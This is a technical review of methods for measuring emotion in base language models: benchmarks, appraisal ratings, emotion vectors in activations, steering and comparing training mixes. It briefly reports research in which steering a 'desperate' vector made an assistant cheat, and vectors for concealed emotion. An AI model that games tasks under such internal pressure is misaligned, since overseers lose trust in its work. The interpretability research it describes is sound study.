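Multiple-choice tests are the easiest to adapt to base models. For EmoBench and four of the five human tests, the researcher can show the model solved examples and compare the probabilities it assigns to the options. The Regulation test needs two answers per question, so the researcher can either offer the six possible pairs as options or take the two most probable thoughts. EICAP-Bench, which *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* also describes, tests whether a model can follow emotions through a conversation. Its multiple-choice format should suit base models too.

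The original EQ-Bench can also work with base models. Given a few solved dialogues as examples, a base model can fill in a line such as "Angry: 7", and the researcher can read the probability it assigns to each number.

EQ-Bench 3 is mostly unsuitable for base models. A base model might write the other person's lines, skip the explanation or end the scene, and the judge could score any of these as a lack of empathy. Cutting the reply off where the speaker changes would help, but the score would still depend heavily on how well the model followed the format. The leaderboard also rates models on qualities such as warmth, assertiveness and moralising, which are closer to disposition than to skill.

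A small base model may score near chance even on the multiple-choice tests, partly because of the same guessing that distorts personality scores. If it scores 23 per cent on the Management test, where chance is 20, it has almost no measurable skill for a data intervention to damage. The researchers would need easier items or a larger model before they could treat an unchanged score as evidence that the intervention did no harm.

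### Knowing the calm response and giving it

A base model may choose a calm response on a test of emotional intelligence but write an angry one when continuing a story. Suppose a test item describes a colleague calling Marta's report worthless in front of the whole team. The model may put 90 per cent of its probability on the answer "Ask him which part he disagrees with". If the same scene appears in a novel, and the text stops just after Marta has knocked over her chair and shouted "Worthless?", the model will probably continue with a tirade.

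The two are consistent because the right answer to the test item is the most effective response, while the right continuation of the novel is what the furious woman would say next. Writing her tirade convincingly takes much of the same knowledge of anger as answering the item. A model that became better at understanding people might write angrier characters if its earlier ones had been implausibly polite.

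The opposite mismatch is also possible. If the colleague's insult were sarcastic ("Another masterpiece, Marta"), a weak model might take it as praise and write that she thanks him. She would seem composed only because the model had missed the insult.

Psychologists make a similar distinction between maximal performance, the best someone can do, and typical performance, what they usually do. Schlegel and colleagues note that the two often differ in people, for instance because of tiredness or mood, and suggest that AI systems can perform at their best in every interaction. Their experiment doesn't test this claim, because the assistants were always answering test questions. Sofroniew and colleagues produced cheating in an assistant by strengthening its "desperate" vector, which suggests that an assistant's behaviour can also vary with its internal state.

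Skill still matters for some dispositions. A speaker can hardly comfort frightened people consistently if the model doesn't recognise fear. But a model that recognises fear could produce a speaker who responds with comfort, cruelty or fear.

### Checking for damage after a data intervention

A developer who has filtered out forum posts full of despair might want to know whether the model now understands despair less well. One overall score would not be enough, because the filtered model might be worse at reading in general. The developer should compare the model's scores on questions about distress with its scores on questions about pleasant emotions and on ordinary reading questions.

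| Questions | Original data | Filtered data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear, sadness and shame | 68% | 59% | −9 points |
| Joy, pride and relief | 70% | 69% | −1 point |
| Reading comprehension without emotion | 66% | 65% | −1 point |

Only the distress score fell, by 9 points, which suggests that the filter removed text the model needed. A similar fall in all three rows would suggest that the model was weaker overall.

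If the scores barely change, the developer still has to show that the test could have detected damage. An equivalence test does this. The researcher decides in advance the largest difference that would count as negligible, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Schlegel and colleagues used this method, with a limit of 0.2 standard deviations, to compare their five tests with new versions written by ChatGPT-4. They gave both versions to 467 people, who averaged 62 per cent on the original tests and 63 per cent on the new ones. The equivalence test confirmed that the difference in difficulty was within the limit.

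For two base models, suppose that the limit is 3 percentage points and that one model is right and the other wrong on 20 per cent of the items. If their overall scores are about equal, the standard error of the difference is roughly

SE = √(0.20 / n)

where n is the number of items. The five human tests have 154 items between them, which gives a standard error of 3.6 points, too large to rule out a 3-point loss. At the usual 5 per cent level, the developer would need about 600 items even if the two scores were identical, and more again to allow for differences between training seeds.

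Machine-written items could supply the extra questions. In a separate study, people judged 88 per cent of ChatGPT-4's new scenarios not to be highly similar to any original one. The quality was uneven, though. People scored 93 per cent on its version of the Emotion Management test, compared with 69 per cent on a short form of the original. They scored 47 per cent on its test of blended emotions, compared with 68 per cent for the original test. New items therefore need a trial with people before use.

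The skill score is most useful alongside a measure of disposition, such as how a named speaker reacts to setbacks.

| Skill | Disposition | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The intervention was too weak, affected a different speaker, or had effects that the tests could not detect. |
| Unchanged | Changed | The speaker reacts differently and the model still understands distress. This is the result a developer wants, if the change is in the right direction. |
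| Lower | Unchanged | The intervention damaged the model's understanding without making the speaker calmer. |
| Lower | Changed | The speaker may be calmer, or the model may no longer recognise upsetting situations. |

When both skill and composure have changed, the developer can ask both models a question about each scene, such as whether the colleague meant to praise Marta, and then compare the speakers' reactions only in scenes that both models understood. If the difference in composure disappears, poor comprehension probably caused it. If it remains, the intervention probably changed how the speaker reacts, and the loss of skill is a separate problem. Skill can also improve, since stories about people coping with setbacks contain a lot of information about emotions.

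### How sharply models separate emotions

A model can keep choosing the right emotion on a test while getting worse at telling apart different experiences of that emotion. For example, it might recognise sadness after both a bereavement and a cancelled holiday, but treat the two as much the same. *Too Categorical to be Human* provides a way to measure this.

The study is based on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from how people evaluate a situation. It uses 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 emotions, and each scenario includes the emotion the respondent is supposed to have felt. Seventy-two people in the United States each rated 30 scenarios from 1 to 11 on 17 dimensions, such as pleasantness, effort, fairness and responsibility. Eight language models rated all 270. For each respondent group or model, the ratings for one emotion form a cloud of points in a 17-dimensional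 space.

The researchers compared clouds using the 2-Wasserstein distance. For two clouds with the same number of points, this means pairing the points in the way that keeps the distances as small as possible, then taking the square root of the mean squared distance. They then calculated

separation ratio = average distance between different emotions / average distance between random halves of the same emotion

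A high ratio means that the emotions are far apart, that each one varies little from scenario to scenario, or both. The last column below shows the ratio after the researchers added noise to the models' ratings.

| Respondent | Between emotions | Within an emotion | Ratio | Ratio with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.65 | 3.60 | 1.29 | – |
| QwQ 32B | 5.31 | 2.80 | 1.90 | 1.51 |
| Phi-4 | 5.32 | 2.50 | 2.13 | 1.61 |
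| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5.38 | 2.22 | 2.43 | 1.66 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 5.44 | 2.15 | 2.53 | 1.80 |

All eight models had higher ratios than people, from 1.90 to 2.53. A simple classifier also identified the emotion much more accurately from a model's ratings than from people's. Its F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances misses and false alarms, were 0.63 to 0.80 for models and 0.26 for people. Given people's ratings, it mistook about half of the shame scenarios for guilt.

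The noise correction matters because each human rating averages the answers of only about 3.7 people, and their disagreements make a single emotion look more varied. Adding equivalent noise to the models' ratings removes more than half of the average gap between the models' ratios and the human ratio. A second correction estimates the human ratio with an unlimited number of raters, which only raises it from 1.29 to 1.39. Every model's ratio remains above the human ratio under both corrections, so the models do seem to have higher ratios, but the size of the difference is much less certain.

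Sharply distinguishing between emotions may help models on emotional-intelligence tests, where each question usually has one correct emotion. An assistant could therefore outscore people on those tests while having a less varied understanding of what each emotion involves.

The ratings can reflect a model's persona as well as its skill. When the researchers gave the eight models a highly neurotic persona, all of them rated the situations as demanding more effort. The two arms being compared should therefore rate the scenarios as the same speaker, or a change in disposition could look like a change in understanding.

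### Following Olmo 3 through training

*Too Categorical to be Human* also tested six checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model: one from pretraining, one from midtraining, the finished base model, and one after each of three post-training stages.

The main experiment required answers in a structured format that base models often fail to produce. For the Olmo checkpoints, the researchers instead asked only for a number and took whichever of the 11 points on the scale had the highest probability, so even a checkpoint that would have continued with a comment received a rating. The question was the same throughout, but the post-trained models received it in their chat format.

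Variation within each emotion was significantly lower than in people at every checkpoint. The distance between emotions started out smaller than in people and changed most after midtraining on reasoning-heavy data. Post-training made little difference to either measure, though it concentrated probability on fewer numbers. Most of the pattern in finished assistants was therefore already present in the base model.

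The pretraining result is the hardest to interpret, because reading the probabilities always produces a rating, even if the rating is meaningless. A checkpoint that strongly favors one number might rate almost everything the same, which could make emotions look uniform and close together. One way to test whether the checkpoint can use the scale at all is to check that it rates happy scenarios as more pleasant than frightening ones.

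The comparison also covers only one model family, Olmo 3, and cannot show which part of the midtraining data mattered. Still, midtraining on text chosen for reasoning seems to have changed how the model separates emotions, so a developer who adds composed stories during midtraining needs a control model that had the same midtraining without them. If variation within fear and sadness fell only in the model trained on the stories, the stories would have narrowed the range of distress it represents, even if its test scores stayed the same.

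## Finding emotion directions in a base model's activations

Unlike questionnaires and emotional-intelligence tests, probes need no answer from the model, only a text for it to read.

The measurements come from the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer of the network reads and adds to. Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,608 numbers for every token. An emotion vector is a direction in that 4,608-dimensional space. If the vector captures the emotion correctly, a token's activations lie further along it when the model represents the emotion more strongly at that token.

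### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues first had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories. They paired each of 171 emotion words with each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence, and requested 12 stories per pair, or 205,200 in total. They banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances. In one "calm" story, a cook hears that the head chef has suddenly retired and keeps cutting vegetables at an even pace.

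The researchers turned these stories into vectors in four steps.

1. The model reads each story, and they average its activations over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. They average the results over the 1,200 stories for each emotion.
3. They subtract the average over all 171 emotions. Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so this step cancels most of the activation due to fences and other subject matter.
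4. They have the model read dialogues with no emotional content and find the main directions in which its activations vary (the principal components), keeping enough of them to cover half of the variance. They then remove these directions from every emotion vector.

If mₑ is the average for emotion e after the second step, m̄ the average over all emotions, and pₖ the neutral directions, each of length one, then

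dₑ = mₑ − m̄

vₑ = dₑ − Σₖ (dₑ · pₖ) pₖ

The reading for a new token with activations h is h · vₑ / ‖vₑ‖, how far h extends along the emotion vector vₑ.

Here is an invented example with three emotions and two dimensions. Suppose the first dimension reflects how short the sentences are, which also varies in neutral dialogue, and that stories about terror happen to use short sentences.

| Emotion | Average activation | After subtracting the overall average (4, 4) | After removing the neutral direction (1, 0) |
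|---|---|---|---|
| Terrified | (5, 7) | (1, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Sad | (4, 3) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Calm | (3, 2) | (−1, −2) | (0, −2) |

If a token from a tersely written instruction manual has activations (9, 4) and one from an ordinary news report has (4, 4), the "terrified" reading is 4 for both. Without the last step, the readings would be 6.6 for the manual and 5.1 for the report, and they would differ purely because of sentence length. "Sad" and "calm" point the same way in this example because only one dimension is left, but a real model has thousands.

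Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their measurements at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They found that the last step reduced noise but that their main results held without it.

### A replication on a base model

Sofroniew and colleagues extracted their emotion vectors from a post-trained assistant. Researchers studying the effect of a change to the pretraining data need vectors from a base model, because post-training also changes emotional activations and could hide that effect or produce a similar one.

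Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 from the same prompt. He read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion, but nobody else checked his judgments. The project took about 30 GPU hours, a small amount compared with training even one model for an experiment.

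Emotions with similar meanings had similar vectors. "Afraid" was closest to "scared", with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction), and "joyful" was closest to "happy" at 0.98. When Hollowell sorted the vectors into ten groups, the joy, anger and fear groups were stable, but many other emotions changed groups when he restarted the sorting from a different random point.

He then found the principal components of the 171 vectors and compared the first two with human ratings of 45 of the emotions.

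| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B base |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along the first component | About 27% | 26.7% |
| Variance along the second component | About 14% | 13.4% |
| First component and human valence ratings | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Second component and human arousal ratings | 0.66 | 0.67 |

With only 45 emotions, the 95 per cent interval for Gemma's valence correlation runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the gap between Gemma's correlation and the other model's 0.81 may be due to chance. The models differ in developer and architecture as well as in post-training, so even a real gap would be weak evidence about the effect of post-training.

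Hollowell counts valence as replicated but not arousal, despite the close match. The valence correlation stayed high from layer 27 to layer 43, whereas the arousal correlation switched between positive and negative in the earlier layers and became reliably positive only from layer 27. The median arousal correlation also fell to 0.43 when he repeated the analysis with random sets of only 27 emotions. His standard is strict but useful for comparing training mixes. If an intervention shifted where the arousal correlation stabilizes by a few layers, the second component at a fixed layer could appear to lose its link with arousal even though the model still represented arousal.

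### What the words alone convey

Stories about terror contain words such as "shaking" and "pulse" even when they never name the emotion. To find out how much of the result came from word choice, Hollowell repeated the extraction using Gemma's word embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before its first layer runs. A word's embedding doesn't depend on context, so "cold" has the same embedding in "cold beer" and "cold stare".

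The first component of these embedding vectors already correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48. This accounts for 23 per cent of the variation in the ratings (the square of the correlation), compared with 52 per cent at layer 31. The arousal correlation was only 0.18 in the embeddings, so the later layers seem to build most of the arousal axis.

This matters for data interventions because training also changes the embeddings. If the added stories often put "breath" and "steady" near pleasant words, the embeddings of those words may shift and change the emotion readings, even if the model still represents a person coping with failure in the same way. Running the embedding analysis on every training mix would show how much of a difference between models appears before they process any context.

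Some evidence shows that Claude Sonnet 4.5's vectors also respond to context. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised only the dose in the cheerful painkiller message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became much more active in later layers but showed no consistent difference in early ones. Negation produced a similar pattern. In early layers, an emotion's vector responded alike to "feeling" and "not feeling" the emotion, but by the late layers its response to the negated version had dropped to nearly zero. Word embeddings alone could not produce either result.

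### What the vectors respond to in ordinary text

A common check on a vector is to find the text that activates it most. Hollowell ran Gemma on 47,274 documents from public sources and found the token that most activated each emotion's vector. For 90 of the 171 vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, white space or a function word such as "the". He calls this count a minimum because he did not judge whether the other 81 top tokens were related to their emotions.

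The emotion vectors still did better than chance. When he put 200 random directions through the same check, 66 per cent of their peaks fell on such tokens. Many of the numbers were also in emotional passages. One of the sources replaces people's names with labels such as "NAME_1", and for 36 emotions the peak fell on the digit in one of these labels, often next to a description of how that person felt. The passages were usually suitable even where the strongest token was not, so averaging a reading over a whole passage is safer than relying on its peak.

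The results for distress are less reassuring. Every vector was more active on its own stories than on ordinary text, but the gap varied from 1.0 to 3.9 standard deviations. Some of the smallest gaps were for "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt". Sixteen vectors for fear-related emotions also shared many of their peaks. The 20 strongest passages for each gave 320 peaks, which fell on only 72 different tokens. Hollowell compares the group to a single detector for a racing heart. A claim that new training data reduced "nervous" but not "afraid" would therefore need much better evidence than a claim that it reduced fear in general.

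Readings for different emotions are also hard to compare. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 12 short messages that each imply an emotion, such as a child's first steps or a break-in, and found that Claude's vectors generally identified the right one. Hollowell tried the same messages on Gemma, and the intended emotion never had the highest reading. Each vector had a different baseline, and some were high whatever the text. After he subtracted each vector's average over the 12 messages, the intended emotion was among the top 15 of 171 every time. He treats this as tentative evidence because he chose the correction after the first attempt failed. He also measured at the end of the user's message, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues measured just before the assistant's reply, where the signal was stronger. Comparing the same vector on different texts avoids the baseline problem.

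### Hidden emotions

A character may be hiding anger even when the reading on the "angry" vector is low. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write dialogues in which a character privately feels one of 15 emotions but displays another, and extracted a second set of vectors from them. These vectors pointed in quite different directions from the story-based ones. They tended to be active when someone denied an emotion that the situation implied, as when a person with good reason to be angry says "it's okay".

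Sofroniew and colleagues call these emotion deflection vectors, because they seem to represent avoiding an emotion rather than privately having it. When the researchers strengthened the fear vector, a character who had received a death threat insisted that he was not afraid. Deflection vectors would help check whether composed stories might teach a model to conceal emotion. Those for pleasant emotions were harder to interpret, so it is best to use the vectors only for anger, fear and similar emotions.

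### The effect of the story writer

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested how much the vectors depend on the stories. They had two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for all 171 emotions. Each model then read both sets, which gave four combinations of reader and writer. Both models are instruction-tuned, so the results may not carry over exactly to base models.

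The choice of writer strongly affected the results for arousal but barely affected those for valence. The first component's highest correlation with human valence ratings was between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations of writer and reader. The second component's correlation with arousal ratings rose above 0.4 in both models with stories by Gemma, but never above about 0.21 in either model with stories by Apertus. Gemma's stories gave better results even when Apertus was reading, so the difference cannot be explained by each model having an advantage on its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and physical signs of arousal, but they did not test this.

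Nine stories per emotion is also far fewer than the 1,200 in the original recipe, which might explain why even the better arousal correlations were below 0.66. The small number of stories cannot explain the difference between the two sets, because both sets were the same size.

The best layer also differed between models. In Apertus, the valence correlation was close to zero in most of the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B, with Gemma's stories, it reached 0.83 at layer 16 of 42 but was 0.10 at layer 28, two-thirds of the way through. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed little between those layers, so valence was probably still represented, but no longer by the first component. A researcher who copied Anthropic's choice of depth would have missed the strong correlation at layer 16. It makes sense to choose the layer using the model trained on the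 original data, then report results from nearby layers for every training mix.

The stories that produce the vectors should be the same for all the models being compared, and preferably come from a different writer than any synthetic training documents. If Claude wrote both, a model trained on the synthetic documents would have seen more text in the style of the stories, and its vectors might differ for that reason alone.

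### Emotional situations without emotion words

A vector that responds to "I am furious" may represent anger or just the word "furious". *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) provides 480 short texts designed to separate the two. The main set has 192 scenes that each evoke one of eight strong emotions, including rage, terror and grief, without naming it. Each scene has a neutral version with the same characters and setting and about the same length.

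In one of the rage scenes, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4 per cent, and the brother merely co-signed the original account. The measurement for an emotion vector is the average difference within pairs:

response = average of [reading on the emotional scene − reading on its neutral version]

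The subtraction removes the vector's baseline as well as much of the effect of topic and length. Another 48 texts vividly describe things like a lathe cutting brass, with nothing at stake for anyone. If a vector responds to these as strongly as to the emotional scenes, it may be tracking vivid writing. Researchers can use a further 48 scenes with milder emotions to test whether the response grows with intensity.

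Keeman checked the texts with three kinds of software. One, which counts words linked to particular emotions, found slightly fewer of them in the emotional scenes than in the neutral ones. A neural classifier that uses context gave the emotional scenes an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, compared with 0.24 for the neutral versions. But it identified the right emotion in only 5 per cent of the emotional scenes, compared with 83 per cent of texts that used emotion words. Keeman takes this to mean that the scenes convey emotion through the situation. It could also mean that some scenes do not clearly convey the intended emotion, and the classifier's seven categories cannot match the eight emotions one to one. Keeman wrote every scene himself, so it would help to have other people read them and name the emotion.

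The third check, a general list of positive and negative words, did find a difference between the two versions. It came from words like "death" and "wrong", which describe the situation. So the pairs rule out emotion words as the explanation for a response, but not other words associated with bad events. The same problem may affect an earlier study by Keeman, which used 96 scenes of the same kind on three models in both base and instruction-tuned versions. In that study, probes trained on the activations separated emotional scenes from neutral ones perfectly, often in quite early layers, where the activations may still depend heavily on individual words.

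Anthropic's prompt for its stories banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so Keeman's claim that earlier test material, including these stories, marks the emotion with words is too strong. But one of the published "happy" stories still describes a man's laugh as "surprised and delighted", so the new scenes are a useful independent check on vectors extracted from such stories. None of the scenes depicts calm, and all are in the third person, so measuring an AI speaker's composure would require new pairs built on the same principle.

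### Whether the model uses the direction

An emotion can be readable from a model's activations without affecting what the model writes. Activations contain a lot of information about a text, and a probe can detect any of it, including information that later layers don't use. Researchers have to change the activations along a direction to find out whether it affects the output.

Steering adds some of the vector to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes whatever is there:

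steering: h′ = h + α × n × v̂

ablation: h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

Here v̂ is the emotion vector scaled to length one, n is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α sets the strength. Ablation sets the reading to zero. Zero may be an unusual reading for a vector with a high baseline, so setting the reading to its average on neutral text can be a fairer test.

Any large enough change to the activations will disturb the output, so the experiment must also test random directions at the same strength. Suppose a base model continues 500 scenes in which Marta's tests keep failing, and a judge model counts the continuations in which she becomes distressed.

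| Change to the activations | Distressed continuations |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Add the "desperate" vector | 46% |
| Add one of 100 random directions | 18% to 27% |
| Remove the "desperate" vector | 11% |
| Remove one of 100 random directions | 19% to 21% |

Adding the "desperate" vector has a much larger effect than adding any random direction, so the vector can cause distressed writing. Removing it reduces distressed writing, which suggests that the model was also using this direction without any intervention. If removing it had made no difference, the model might have been relying on other directions that carry the same information.

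Random directions are a fairly weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions most of them have little to do with the text. A stronger control is to shuffle the emotion labels on the stories and extract vectors as usual, since the resulting vectors come from the same activations but should not represent any particular emotion. Adding the vector for a different unpleasant emotion would show whether the effect is specific to desperation.

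### Steering evidence

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it completed "He feels" and "I feel". Adding an emotion vector made the matching emotion word more likely in both cases, but the sampled text depended on the speaker. With the "angry" vector, the text about "he" described a man with clenched fists and bared teeth, while the text in the assistant's voice described the assistant as seeming to function properly. A base model may not show the same contrast, since post-training teaches the assistant how to talk about itself.

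They tested steering mainly on preferences. They listed 64 activities, from explaining science in simple terms to helping someone commit fraud, asked the assistant to choose between them in all 4,032 ordered pairs, and converted the choices into Elo ratings. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector more tended to have lower ratings (−0.74).

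These correlations could exist without either vector affecting the choice, so the researchers steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities, but not the other half. Adding "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would then choose a steered activity over a previously equal alternative 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent of the time with "hostile".

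They repeated this with 35 vectors. Each vector's effect closely followed its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85). General disruption does not easily explain this, since it would not raise ratings for pleasant emotions and lower them for unpleasant ones. The strength of the steering is more of a concern, because some of the change in ratings may come from the model losing track of what the activity was. When the researchers asked the model to describe defrauding elderly people while adding the "blissful" vector at a moderate strength, it called the fraud delightful. At the strength used in the preference experiment, it talked about brightening someone's day and did not mention fraud.

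In the same experiment, each vector's correlation with preference was about the same at every layer, but steering strongly affected preferences only in the middle layers. A probe at other layers would have predicted the model's preferences just as well, even though the model apparently did not use the direction there.

Direct evidence is more limited for base models. Hollowell notes that, according to an appendix to the Anthropic study, steering Claude's base model with emotion vectors shifted its measured preferences. This suggests that the directions influence choices before post-training, though a stated preference between tasks differs from a speaker's reaction to failure. Hollowell did not steer Gemma 2 27B, so his results show only that its emotion directions are readable. He has released the vectors and proposes adding them before, within and after layers 22 to 26, where their arrangement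 settles into its later form, to find out where they affect what the model writes.

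## Comparing emotion activations between two models

Suppose a developer trains one base model on the original corpus and another on that corpus plus stories about composure. Both models read the scene in which Marta's sixth test fails, and the developer wants to know whether the "desperate" vector is less active in the second model. If the models were trained separately, extracting the vector from the first and measuring it in both could give a meaningless reading in the second, because the models don't share coordinates.

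The individual numbers in a residual stream have no fixed meaning. Leaving aside some details of how networks rescale their activations, anyone could rotate all the activations of a model and adjust its weights to compensate. If Q is a rotation and W is a matrix that reads from the residual stream, then

h′ = Qh and W′ = WQᵀ, so W′h′ = WQᵀQh = Wh

The rotated model writes the same text as the original. But if desperation lies along (1, 0) in the original, it might lie along (0, 1) in the rotated model. A token with a desperation of 3 would then have activations (3, 0) in the original and (0, 3) in the rotated model, so the original vector would give 3 in the original model and 0 in the rotated one. In a space of 4,608 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.015, positive or negative, so an emotion vector from an unrelated model would barely measure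 that emotion.

### Which models share coordinates

Checkpoints of a single training run largely share coordinates, because training changes the parameters gradually. A base model and its post-trained version usually do too, because post-training starts from the base model's parameters. Two arms that branch from one pretraining checkpoint should also share coordinates for the same reason, though they may diverge during midtraining.

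Two models pretrained from scratch have no trained ancestor in common. Using the same seed gives them identical initial parameters, but those parameters contain no emotion concepts, and different training data could lead the models to learn the concepts along different directions. The safest assumption is that such models don't share coordinates unless a test shows otherwise.

### Three ways to compare

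If the models share coordinates, the simplest method is to keep one probe fixed. The researcher takes the vector v̂_A from model A, scaled to length one, and measures the activations h of both models along it:

fixed-probe change = h_B · v̂_A − h_A · v̂_A

This shows whether the original direction has become more or less active. It assumes that the direction still means the same thing in model B.

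Another method is to extract the vectors again in each model, from the same stories, and give each model its own probe:

own-probe change = h_B · v̂_B − h_A · v̂_A

Measuring each model with its own emotion vectors does not require the two models to share coordinates, and it shows how active each model's version of a concept is. However, the concept may have changed between the models. For example, training on stories about composure might move the "desperate" vector closer to the "determined" vector.

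When the models do share coordinates, the two measures are related:

own-probe change = (h_B − h_A) · v̂_A + h_B · (v̂_B − v̂_A)

The term with h_B − h_A is the fixed-probe change, and the term with v̂_B − v̂_A is the effect of the direction moving. Suppose model A has a desperation reading of 3.0 on its own vector, while model B has 2.4 on A's vector and 2.9 on its own. On A's vector, desperation appears to fall by 0.6, or a fifth. When each model is read on its own vector, it falls by only 0.1, because the concept lies along a slightly different direction in model B.

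The remaining method compares how the emotions are arranged relative to each other. If a_e and b_e are the vectors for emotion e in the two models, the researcher finds the rotation W and scale s that minimise

Σₑ ‖b_e − s W a_e‖², subject to WᵀW = I

A good fit means the arrangements are similar. Restricting the map to rotations is important because an unrestricted linear map could match 171 vectors in 4,608 dimensions almost perfectly, however different the arrangements were. It is also best to test the map on emotions left out of the fit.

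Researchers can avoid the map by calculating the cosine similarity between every pair of emotions within each model and comparing the two tables. If "desperate" has moved from "afraid" towards "determined", the entries for those pairs will differ. Neither the map nor the tables measure how active an emotion is in a particular scene. Researchers can use a map to convert model A's emotion vector for a fixed-probe reading in model B, but they should fit that map to activations on neutral text, because a map fitted to the emotion vectors would hide part of any change in them.

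### Correcting for scale and baseline

If all of model B's activations are 1.5 times as long as model A's, its readings will be 1.5 times as high even if nothing about emotion has changed. One way to correct for this is to use cosine similarity, which divides each reading by the length of that token's activations. But a token's cosine also falls when something unrelated to emotion makes its activations longer. For example, a reading of 2 gives a cosine of 0.05 if the activations have length 40, but 0.04 if they have length 50.

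A single scale for each model avoids this. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, set the strength of their steering relative to the root mean square length of a model's activations on neutral text:

R = √(average of ‖h‖² over all neutral tokens)

Dividing readings by R works equally well for measurement.

Baselines can also differ between models. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. At each size, he applied the tuned model's 171 emotion vectors to both versions on 500 neutral dialogues, then averaged the readings for each emotion to get each model's activation profile.

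| Size | Correlation between base and tuned profiles | After subtracting each model's average activations |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.997 | 0.83 |
| 9B | 0.999 | −0.12 |
| 27B | 0.999 | 0.95 |

Most of the near-perfect agreement came from the baselines, so a high correlation between raw profiles is weak evidence that two models respond to emotional text in the same way. The negative figure at 9B doesn't mean that tuning reversed the model's emotions, since a few highly variable dimensions account for the disagreement.

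### Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues used fixed probe vectors to compare the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave both models neutral questions and emotionally challenging prompts. In one challenging prompt, a user who has stopped talking to most people asks the AI not to object. In another, the user calls the AI basically perfect. They measured each probe vector's cosine similarity with the activations at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply.

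The activation profiles of the two models correlated at 0.83 on the neutral prompts and 0.67 on the challenging ones. After post-training, vectors for subdued emotions such as "brooding", "gloomy", "reflective" and "vulnerable" were more active, while "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" were less active. The overall shift was towards lower valence and lower arousal, with lively emotions becoming less active whether they were pleasant or unpleasant. The shift was larger in later layers, which fits the researchers' view that these layers reflect the tone of the reply the model is about to write.

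The shifts on the two sets of prompts correlated at 0.90 and were somewhat larger on the challenging set. Post-training therefore seems to have changed the assistant's general tone much more than its particular reaction to difficult situations. These invented readings for the "gloomy" vector illustrate why the distinction matters for emotional dispositions.

| Model | Neutral prompts | Challenging prompts | Reaction to challenge |
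|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Post-trained | 0.025 | 0.048 | 0.023 |
| Change | +0.015 | +0.018 | +0.003 |

The reaction to challenge has barely changed, but a researcher who looked only at the challenging prompts would report a rise of 0.018. Part of such a general shift could come from the measuring position. Post-training teaches the model to begin a reply at the end of the assistant's label, so it may change the activations there regardless of the prompt. Measuring at other positions would help show how much of the shift is specific to that point.

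Sofroniew and colleagues assumed that the vectors kept their meaning across the two models and did not measure whether the directions had moved. In support, they cite the sensible pattern of results and earlier evidence that the model's representations were stable. If the vectors fit the base model poorly, most of its readings would probably be weaker, which can't easily explain why some emotions rose and others fell. Repeating the comparison with vectors from the base model would test the assumption more directly.

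The choice of speaker is a bigger complication, because the base model already answered as an assistant created by Anthropic. The comparison is therefore between a base model's imitation of an AI assistant and the assistant that post-training produced. If the base model learned its imitation from older chatbots that were more cheerful than Claude Sonnet 4.5, some of the fall in "cheerful" could come from that difference. If its only training text about AI had been science fiction, it might have imitated a frightened or hostile assistant, and the same post-training could then have made the assistant more cheerful.

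Researchers comparing two training mixes can also measure emotion activations before a human character speaks, to check whether a difference appears only for AI assistants.

### What changed across the Gemma 2 models

Hollowell also extracted vectors separately from all six Gemma 2 models, using the stories from his earlier replication. Instruction tuning made little difference to the vectors' arrangement. Averaged over the three sizes, the main component's correlation with human valence ratings rose by 0.06, and the second component's correlation with arousal ratings fell by 0.08. Both changes were smaller than the 0.15 threshold he had set in advance.

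That threshold was probably too high because it was calculated as if the base and tuned correlations were independent, although both use ratings of the same 45 emotions. When Hollowell accounted for this overlap in an unplanned analysis, both changes were reliably different from zero. His results therefore support a small effect of tuning rather than none.

He then compared the models' tables of similarities between emotions, scoring agreement with a cosine, where 1 means identical tables. In nine comparisons between models that differed only in size or only in tuning, the scores ranged from 0.992 to 0.996. To measure how much the choice of stories could change a table, he repeatedly resampled the stories for one model at a time and compared the resulting tables. In every model, 95 per cent of these comparisons scored at least 0.9976, so the differences between models were larger than the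 sampling of stories would explain.

But resampling stories doesn't measure how much two training runs of the same model would differ. Two copies of Gemma 2 trained with different seeds might also agree at only 0.995.
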